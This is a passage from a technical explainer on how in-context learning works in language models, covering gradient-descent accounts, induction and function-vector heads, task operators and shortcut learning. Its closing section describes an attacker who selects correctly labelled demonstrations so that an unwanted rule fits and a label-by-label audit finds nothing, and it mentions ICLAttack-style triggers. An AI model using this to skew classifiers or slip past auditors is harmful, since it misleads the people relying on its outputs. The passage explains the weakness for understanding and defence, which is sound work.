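Here η is no longer a step size. N is the amount of training, D is the number of training tasks, ΔL is how much better recall does on those tasks, and C is a penalty for recall's extra complexity. The constants α and γ control how fast evidence builds up during training, and β controls the size of the penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by how far standard software could compress the code and data for each predictor.

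Early in training, N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the first term grows and the network can switch to recall. More tasks delay this change because they raise C and reduce the advantage of recall. With only three fitted constants, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues found similar patterns in a classification task and in predicting draws from an urn.

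They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. On the urn task, networks drifted slowly towards recall even when there were many training tasks, so an ability to generalize that looks permanent may be fading very slowly. The formula allows both outcomes, because the time until networks switch to recall approaches infinity as ΔL approaches zero. Other researchers have also seen in-context learning appear and then fade during long training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the network in its experiments ended up combining stored knowledge with information from the prompt.

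Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks relied more on recall, which seems to contradict the finding that larger language models follow unfamiliar labels more readily than small ones. A likely explanation is that ordinary text contains far more tasks than any model could store separately. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text, so the threshold has no direct equivalent for ordinary text.

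### Demonstrations as a change to the weights

The gradient-descent construction needs linear attention and carefully chosen weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that needs neither. It concerns an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network that begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query position when the prompt contains no demonstrations, and let a + δ be the output when it does. The demonstrations then change Wa into W(a + δ). A network without the demonstrations would compute the same thing if W were replaced by W + ΔW, where

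ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is the missing part. For example, with single numbers, let W = 4, a = 2 and δ = 1. With the demonstrations, the result is 4 × (2 + 1) = 12. Without them, ΔW = (4 × 1 × 2)/2² = 2, and the result is also (4 + 2) × 2 = 12.

The update is small in the sense that it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and its entries have the smallest sum of squares of any matrix that would have the same effect. It can still be large if the demonstrations change the attention output a lot.

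The theorem assumes that a is not zero. In real transformers, each layer's input is also added to its output, and the full version of the theorem accounts for this by updating a vector as well as the matrix. The network never computes either update. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two ways of computing the outputs differed by about a millionth.

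The update also depends on the query, unlike a change made by fine-tuning, so a new query generally needs a new update. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the separate updates with a single fixed one, but they tested this only on a one-layer regression network.

The theorem explains less than the paper's title suggests. It holds even for an untrained network or a nonsensical prompt, so it cannot explain why good demonstrations lead to good answers. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding a prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of updates that resembles gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive updates can take that form. Their evidence that the updates amount to learning is an experiment on a transformer trained on regression, in which the implicit updates and ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reduced the error in similar ways and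 pointed in similar directions. With linear attention and suitable weights, the update is exactly the single gradient step derived above.

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a related equivalence under narrower conditions in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. With squared-error loss, a linear output and fixed input features, adapting a model's parameters and adapting through its context both amount to ridge regression on those features.

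### From regression networks to language models

A large language model may not run the same algorithm that a transformer could run, or does run after training on regression. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make this objection in detail. The regression networks were trained only on lists of input-output pairs from one family of tasks, while language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text that contains few such lists.

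Shen and colleagues also compared the construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the construction's matrices would be zero, but the real matrices had far fewer entries close to zero. This is the weaker part of their case because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and a network that stored inputs and outputs in a different coordinate system could do the same computation with hardly any zeros.

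A more serious problem is that the order of the demonstrations can greatly affect a language model's output. Order makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which adds up the errors on all the examples. It does affect versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time, but when Shen and colleagues tested two of these on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order.

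They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight demonstrations they had used in prompts. In-context learning usually gave higher accuracy. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached only 42% with eight demonstrations and needed 512 to reach 69%. The ten most likely next tokens under the two methods also overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders.

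These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that a small linear model exists somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried updating parts of single layers but could not search every possible part, and they concede that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a claim.

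Dai and colleagues had earlier reported direct evidence from language models, in which demonstrations and fine-tuning seemed to change internal activations in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn in context, and found similarity scores about as high. They also pointed out that in gradient descent, the change to a layer depends on the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit raised the average similarity of the changes in attention output from 0.102 to 0.167, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. This leaves room for a looser connection between in-context learning and gradient descent, but the scores are still low.

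Defenders of the gradient-descent account can reply that it also covers nonlinear functions. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that feed-forward layers can convert the inputs into more useful features, and attention can then perform a gradient step on those features. Their networks learned to fit sine waves this way, but the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in larger models. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the idea to prompts that include a score for each earlier answer, and state that the correspondence is exact only under simplifying assumptions.

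Another reply uses evidence from language models. They tend to repeat the grammatical structure of a sentence they have just read, an effect called structural priming. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who argue from this effect that in-context learning involves an implicit update driven by prediction error. Gradient descent makes this kind of update, since the bracket (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) in its formula is the error on each example. But many other learning methods also correct errors, and an account based on Bayesian inference also predicts that a model's behaviour will shift steadily as examples accumulate. Researchers have to examine the components inside a language model to find out which procedure it uses.

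## The attention heads that carry a demonstrated task

Researchers looking for the mechanism of in-context learning have mostly studied attention heads, because only they carry information from the demonstrations to the query. The first candidate was the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Later experiments indicated that performance on few-shot tasks depends mainly on other heads, whose combined output encodes the demonstrated task.

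### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again much later. An induction head then makes B more likely as the next token. It depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At the position of B, the earlier head attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to B's vector. The vector now encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.
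2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at B's position matches, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, in a form that raises B's probability.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why one layer is not enough for this. Before the first step, nothing in B's vector connects it with A, so a head at the second A cannot pick it out. The head could easily find the first A, but that A's vector contains no information about B because heads cannot use later positions.

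*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads by giving models a repeated sequence of random tokens. For each token in the repeat, the test checked whether a head attended to the token that had followed it the first time and raised the probability of that token coming next. A model cannot have memorized a random sequence in training, so a head that passes must be copying from the prompt, whatever tokens it contains.

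Exact copying would not be enough to label the film reviews. If each demonstration has the form "review → label", the last token before the answer is an arrow, and an arrow came before every label in the prompt. An exact induction head would therefore promote all the labels, regardless of the review. To choose between them, a head has to match on something more abstract, such as whether the review before the arrow was favourable.

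Olsson and colleagues proposed that some induction heads carry a demonstrated task. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found a head that passed the random-token test for induction heads and also handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number in each line depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions.

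### The loss at the 50th and 500th tokens

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. However, they did not measure in-context learning by accuracy on demonstrated tasks. They measured how much easier ordinary text becomes to predict as more of it accumulates. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and their measure, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, is

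loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts. The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there, almost regardless of model size. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with one layer, which cannot form induction heads, hardly improved on this measure.

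Two experiments by Olsson and colleagues strengthened the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. First, they changed the architecture so that each position's key could include the previous token's key, making the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then improved at in-context learning too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Second, they disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, which removed almost all of the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

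They had no such test for their large models, where the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together. They acknowledged that something else might form in the same period and cause both, such as a general ability to combine heads from different layers.

### Function vectors

A model that answers "Egypt" with "Cairo", after demonstrations about Greece and China, cannot have copied the answer from the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that tell the rest of the network which task the demonstrations show. For each task t, they collected a set P of prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged each head's output a at the last token:

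ā = (1/|P|) Σ a(p), summed over the prompts p in P

They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer showed the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt p̃, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer y:

effect = f(p̃ with a replaced by ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. If the right answer has a probability of 0.12 after the shuffled prompt and 0.20 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.08. Each head's score is its average effect over many prompts and tasks.

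Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads and added up their average outputs for a task to get that task's *function vector*. They then added this vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a query with no demonstrations. On six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation, this raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. The tests included only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

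The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word means, it gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in the layers that follow rather than containing the answers itself. A vector for capital cities can only help a model that already knows the capitals, so most of these results concern what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

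Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar with a simpler method. They took the whole activation at the arrow after the last input, at a middle layer, and inserted it at the same layer in a prompt containing only a new input and an arrow. Because the activation could also contain information about the query, they extracted it using a dummy query. Across 18 tasks and several open models, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations.

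Hendel and colleagues also tested what happened when the vector and the demonstrations conflicted. When a prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense, but the inserted vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. At the middle layer, then, the vector had largely replaced the demonstrations as the source of the rule. They caution that their tasks were simple and every answer was a single token.

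### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

By 2023 there were two candidates for the main mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* using ablation, which means disabling part of a network to measure what depends on it. They replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts from different tasks, which removes information about the current prompt but keeps the output at a normal strength.

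If ablating a set of heads lowers accuracy more than ablating the same number of random heads, the model depends on that set for the task. Ablation does not show what the heads contribute. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, treats necessity as only the first of several tests. A stricter test is to move a head's activation from a prompt that requires one operation to a matched prompt that requires another, and check whether the model switches operations. A lack of effect also does not prove that a head is idle, since other heads may perform the same function.

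Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on 45 tasks. They scored every head twice, once with the random-token test for induction and once with Todd and colleagues' measure for function vector heads, and compared the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so the two scores were still related.

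This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, but less than when they removed function vector heads. Some of the removed heads scored highly on both measures, so the researchers repeated the experiment without removing any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially.

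To avoid choosing heads that favoured particular tasks, the study used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and the other 19 to measure accuracy. The result held in all 12 models when heads were removed by score alone, and the gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, both kinds mattered about equally. Because the conclusion can change within this range of sizes, it may not hold for current frontier models, which have far more than 7 billion weights.

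Yin and Steinhardt trace the earlier disagreement mainly to the choice of metric. They also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a head that copies them makes later tokens easier to predict. That head helps little when the model must produce an antonym that isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues were largely right about the loss difference, but it is a poor measure of how well a model learns from demonstrations.

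Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated the two abilities during training. They trained a model with a billion weights in the usual way, and a second one that received no training signal for any token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier identical pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. By the end, the second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the first's. (Excluding the same number of tokens at random hardly affected copying.)

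The second model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6% on 34 tasks that require generating an answer instead of extracting it from the input. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in a demonstration by chance. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the demonstrations, the second model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one only 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from copying. Yet the second model appeared to get worse at in-context learning as training went on, as measured by the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens.

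### From induction heads to function vector heads

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. Using public training snapshots of the seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads shifted from high induction scores to high function vector scores during training, and none shifted in the opposite direction.

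Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Learning induction first may make the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn, or function vector heads may combine induction with something else. The second explanation fits their ablations less well, since removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. The first is also incomplete, because some function vector heads never had a high induction score.

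Şahin and colleagues' experiment weakens the idea that induction has to come first. The model with suppressed copying formed fewer and weaker induction heads, but it still developed function vector heads and learned the non-copying tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. It still formed some induction heads, so the experiment cannot rule out that a few are needed. The main comparison also used only one training run per condition.

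The balance between induction heads and function vector heads also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: a standard 36-layer transformer, one that began shallow and grew by duplicating its own layers, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, though function vector heads remained important. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that already behaved as induction heads before their layers were duplicated.

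### A circuit for arbitrary labels

A function vector shows that information about the task reaches the query, but not how the network extracts it from the demonstrations. Gao and Gao traced the whole route for one kind of task, labeling short sentences with words such as "foo" and "bar". They used three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) and up to 12 demonstrations.

The circuit resembles induction, but it matches the classes of sentences instead of exact tokens. In Qwen, about 20 heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's vector. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call "readers", compare the class of the new sentence with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match.

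To test each step, they built pairs of prompts that differed in one place and moved activations from one prompt to the other. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt changed Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats, and 86% of that change passed through the attention values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class changed the margin by 2.87 nats, of which 2.35 passed through the keys at those positions. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class made almost no difference. The label is therefore stored in the values, which heads copy, and the class in the keys, which heads match against.

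Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No single reader was responsible for more than 0.09 nats, so removing heads one at a time would have revealed little. About two dozen other heads, the "brakes", push against the most recent label. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

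Gao and Gao also ran the reverse of an ablation, keeping 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads working normally at the final position and replacing the output of all the others there. The margin was higher than in the intact model, partly because many of the replaced heads normally lower it. Keeping 189 random heads instead did not reproduce the behaviour. This shows that the selected heads are enough to read the stored labels, although the heads at earlier positions, which store those labels, were still intact.

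The reader heads' copying depends on a label having appeared at least twice. Heads in the early layers detect the repeated label. Without that signal, the reader heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the prompt, which doesn't help them favour any label. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. The signal is weaker in Llama, which still produced a label on 67% of prompts with no repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen.

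Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, and it developed such a gate only when they made the right answer unpredictable in prompts without a repeated label. This suggests that the gate exists because labels that never repeat are weak evidence of a consistent rule.

The circuit helps explain why Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads play such a small role. The readers do a kind of induction, but the random-token test for induction heads selects heads that copy exact sequences. In Llama, the heads that scored highest on that test kept the readers from copying labels, and removing those heads raised the margin by about a nat. Different heads also fill the same roles in different models. This may be partly due to chance. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that the random starting weights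 of a small attention-only transformer determine which of several possible circuits it learns.

Gao and Gao extended the analysis to labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the ordinary meaning of the words. The margin is then R + P with ordinary labels and R − P with reversed ones, so measuring both gives R and P. In four base models from the Qwen3 family, the values in nats were:

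| Weights | R | P | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |

Jerry Wei and colleagues found that only large models follow reversed labels. In this family, even the smallest model had readers, brakes and a working gate. Both influences grew with model size, but the demonstrations' influence grew faster. A shift in the balance between existing parts may therefore explain what looks like a new ability in large models. Instruction tuning multiplied both R and P by about 2.5 in the 4-billion-weight model, so their ratio barely changed.

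Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, with no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent. This is closer to the regression networks than it sounds, since one gradient step there also amounts to a sum of demonstrated outputs weighted by similarity to the query. But retrieval only lets the model match on classes it already represents. For example, the models never learned to sort words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many demonstrations they had. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label positions by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%.

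The account covers only two-class labelling of short sentences, and parts of it fail even on that task. A formula fitted to the reader heads' attention on prompts with 12 demonstrations did not predict their attention on prompts with 18.

### Task operators

Function-vector and task-vector methods add or insert the same vector for every query. A fixed vector may be enough when it only has to specify the task, but not when the demonstrations change how the model should process each part of the input. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) derives a replacement for the demonstrations that depends on the query.

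An attention head's output u is a weighted average over positions. Let w be the share of attention that goes to positions outside the demonstrations, and let u′ be what the head would output if it could attend only to those positions. Let b be the contribution from the demonstrations. Then

u = wu′ + b

Suppose a head puts 75% of its attention on a demonstration with the value 8 and 25% on the query with the value 4. Its output is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Without the demonstration, all the attention would go to the query and the output would be 4. Adding the demonstration therefore multiplies the original output by w = 0.25 and adds b = 6, which gives 0.25 × 4 + 6 = 7.

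Like Dherin and colleagues' theorem, this identity holds even for a useless prompt, so the empirical question is whether w and b stay similar enough across queries for their averages to replace the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues averaged them over 32 queries, for every head and for each type of position, and called the result a "task operator". They then applied it to new queries without demonstrations. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on five of the tasks was as follows:

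| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalizing | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Translation | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Maths word problems | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

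All the methods did well on capitalizing, but task vectors recovered little of the ability to reverse a sequence or remove duplicates. The operator did not help on a set of harder maths problems, where demonstrations barely helped either. Eight demonstrations raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 27.6% to 28.8%, and accuracy with the operator was 25.4%.

Xiong and colleagues tested where the useful information sits by applying the operator only at the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the words and symbols around each input. In Qwen3-4B, this restriction made no difference to capitalizing, but it lowered accuracy on reversing from 39.1% to 7.8%, because reversing also requires the operator to act on the content of the input and on the answer as the model writes it. Earlier studies found a compact task vector partly because they chose tasks for which one was sufficient.

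For the maths problems, the prompts asked the model to think step by step, and the task operator acted on every token of the written reasoning as well as on the answer. The results show that a task operator can reproduce much of the effect of demonstrations on a chain of thought, but they give little evidence of how much of a problem the network solves internally before it starts to write.

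## Ambiguous examples and the rule the model prefers

We can know which attention heads carry a task to the query without knowing which task they will carry when the demonstrations fit several. The demonstrations below, like the three film reviews, are underspecified, meaning that more than one rule fits them. The labels could depend on whether the reviewer was pleased, or on whether the review is about a film or a restaurant.

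| Demonstration | Label | Sentiment rule | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I could watch this film every week. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup arrived cold. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude waiters and stale bread. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The query "The best pasta in town" would help tell the rules apart, because the sentiment rule labels it 1 and the topic rule labels it 0. Both rules label "A gripping thriller" 1, so that query would not help.

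One answer could be a fluke, so Si and colleagues tested each pair of rules on 1,200 separating queries, placed after prompts with eight demonstrations per label. They measured the share of answers that agreed with each rule. The two shares add up to 100% because the rules disagree on every query. A share of 50% can mean either that the model has no preference between the rules or that it gave every query the same label.

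### The preferences of two GPT-3 models

Si and colleagues tested davinci, an original GPT-3 model, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. For each of the four tasks, they paired the intended rule with several alternatives. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the intended rule for some of these pairs.

| Intended rule | Alternative rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
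| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment of a review | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment of a review | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| Sentiment of a review | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Overlap in wording | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Yes or no answer to a question | Opening word of the question | 39.8 | 79.7 |
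| Toxicity of a comment | Religion mentioned | 51.4 | 42.0 |

The models nearly always followed sentiment over topic, except for davinci, which followed topic on 44% of the queries where the two conflicted. On the two tasks that involve pairs of texts, davinci mostly followed the alternative rule, while text-davinci-002 preferred the intended rule every time. Instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, but its pretraining data was also different, so the cause is uncertain. Neither model had a clear preference on toxicity.

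### What instructions could and could not change

A user might really want to sort reviews by topic or punctuation, so Si and colleagues tried to steer the models towards the alternative rules. They added an instruction, used label words that named the feature, or put a short explanation before each label. In a fourth condition, they replaced half the demonstrations with ones that fit only the alternative. On reviews, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative rule on these percentages of queries:

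| Alternative rule | No help | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Separating demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 38.3 | 12.8 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9 | about 15 | 3.4 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

When explicitly instructed to answer 1 for an exclamation mark and 0 for a full stop, the model usually went on classifying sentiment. An instruction about topic worked almost perfectly. With davinci, instructions lowered the share of answers that followed the alternative by an average of 2.4 points across all the tasks.

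The last column is the strangest, since separating demonstrations ought to settle the matter. Suppose a learner allows for mistakes and assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. If rule A fits n_A of the demonstrations and rule B fits n_B, then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [(1 − ε)/ε]^(n_A − n_B) × [P(A) / P(B)]

In the punctuation prompts, the punctuation rule fit all 16 demonstrations and the sentiment rule fit only eight. With ε = 0.1, the first factor is 9⁸, or about 43 million. Such a learner would have to start out more than 43 million times as confident in the sentiment rule as in the punctuation rule to still prefer it after the demonstrations. The model text-davinci-002 followed the sentiment rule 98% of the time.

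More plausibly, the model hardly considered punctuation as a rule. Si and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognizing some features, such as overlap in wording. Explanations that stated how each review ended helped the punctuation rule most, but the resulting 49.5% is still no better than chance.

### A preference for simple rules

When examples fit more than one rule, a model may choose the simplest. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by giving GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits. In one set of prompts, the label matched both the first digit and the majority of three other digits. On queries where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to copy the first digit. Its answers agreed more with the majority rule when the demonstrations fit only that rule, so it could use either.

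A learner can favour simple rules without any explicit penalty for complexity. A string of five digits has ten possible majority rules, one for each choice of three positions, but only one rule that copies the first digit. Suppose a learner gives each family a probability of 50%, so each majority rule gets 5%. If the demonstrations fit copying and rule out nine of the majority rules, copying is still ten times as likely as the one that remains.

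Deora and colleagues apply the same reasoning to small transformers that they trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous s symbols. For a sequence X of T symbols from a vocabulary of V, the evidence for a given s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ fit − [Vˢ(V − 1)/2] log T

With three symbols, the number in brackets is 3 for s = 1 and 27 for s = 3. The longer dependence is therefore favored only if it improves the fit enough to offset this difference. Transformers trained on a mixture of both kinds of sequence behaved this way. Transformers trained only on the longer dependence did not use the simpler rule, even on sequences that followed it. The preference for simple rules therefore came from the mixture of training tasks and not from the architecture alone.

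This helps reconcile GPT-4's behaviour with the results on reviews. "Ends in an exclamation mark" is a very simple rule, but the model preferred sentiment by 99 to 1. As with GPT-3 and words spelled backwards, the rule was short but not easy for the model. Training text presumably contains far more examples of reviews sorted by opinion than by punctuation.

### Shortcuts and model size

A shortcut is a rule based on a surface feature that happens to coincide with the label in the demonstrations. To test whether models use shortcuts, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added an ordinary word or a neutral sentence to every demonstration with one of the labels, keeping all the labels correct. They then added the same text to test inputs whose correct label was the other one.

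With four demonstrations, adding the word lowered OPT-13B's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 96.0% to 75.4%, and adding the sentence lowered it to 62.3%. When Tang and colleagues added the text only to the demonstrations or only to the test inputs, accuracy changed by less than five points, so the added text did not simply make the reviews harder to read. OPT-13B still followed sentiment on most of these queries, which fits the GPT-3 results. But on product reviews, the sentence lowered OPT-2.7B's accuracy from 89.3% to 30.7%, so that model followed the shortcut on most queries.

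Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their results for the OPT models only partly support this. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over four classification datasets and over two datasets that required the model to extract a name or date from a sentence.

| Weights | Classification, added word | Classification, added sentence | Extraction, added word |
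|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8.8 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 | 4.7 |

With the added word, only the largest model stands out on classification. With the added sentence, size makes little difference, and on extraction the larger models did better. The comparison between two GPT-2 models is even less informative, because the smaller one was already close to guessing without a shortcut.

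Accuracy fell further when only one of eight demonstrations contained the added text than when four did. Rewriting the demonstrations for one label in a Biblical or Shakespearean style also created a shortcut, which a reader might not notice. Selecting the prompts that scored best on ordinary inputs did not help. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also found that few-shot prompting was not enough to stop models from using shortcuts.

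### Misleading a model with true labels

The choice of examples alone can create a shortcut. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used real examples with correct labels, but picked the longest ones from one class and the shortest from the other. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights. Accuracy fell on inputs whose length did not match the examples for their class.

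The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew stronger with more. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce it. Model size made no consistent difference. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more demonstrations weakened the shortcut. The tasks and models differed, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

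GPT-3 almost entirely ignored length when the examples could also be explained by sentiment. Schoch and Ji report their main results on two datasets designed to be difficult, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on paraphrases. A model is probably more likely to use a shortcut such as length when it is less sure of the intended rule. Schoch and Ji also countered a length bias from fine-tuning by using demonstrations with the opposite bias.

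An attacker who chooses the demonstrations can use the same method to make an unwanted rule fit them perfectly. Suppose a company keeps a stock of honestly labelled reviews, both positive and negative, of films and restaurants. An attacker who wants the model to label restaurant reviews negative can leave out the positive restaurant reviews and the negative film reviews, which produces the four demonstrations at the start of this section. An auditor who checks the labels one by one will find nothing wrong, because the problem is the missing reviews.

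The same thing can happen by accident in a short prompt. If half of all reviews have some irrelevant feature, the chance that it appears in exactly those labelled 1 is 1 in 16 with four random demonstrations, but only 1 in 65,536 with 16. An attacker can create this match in a prompt of any length, but still needs a feature that the model will readily use. Not every feature qualifies, since punctuation had almost no effect on GPT-3. A deliberate trigger, such as the one in ICLAttack, must also be a feature the model readily uses.

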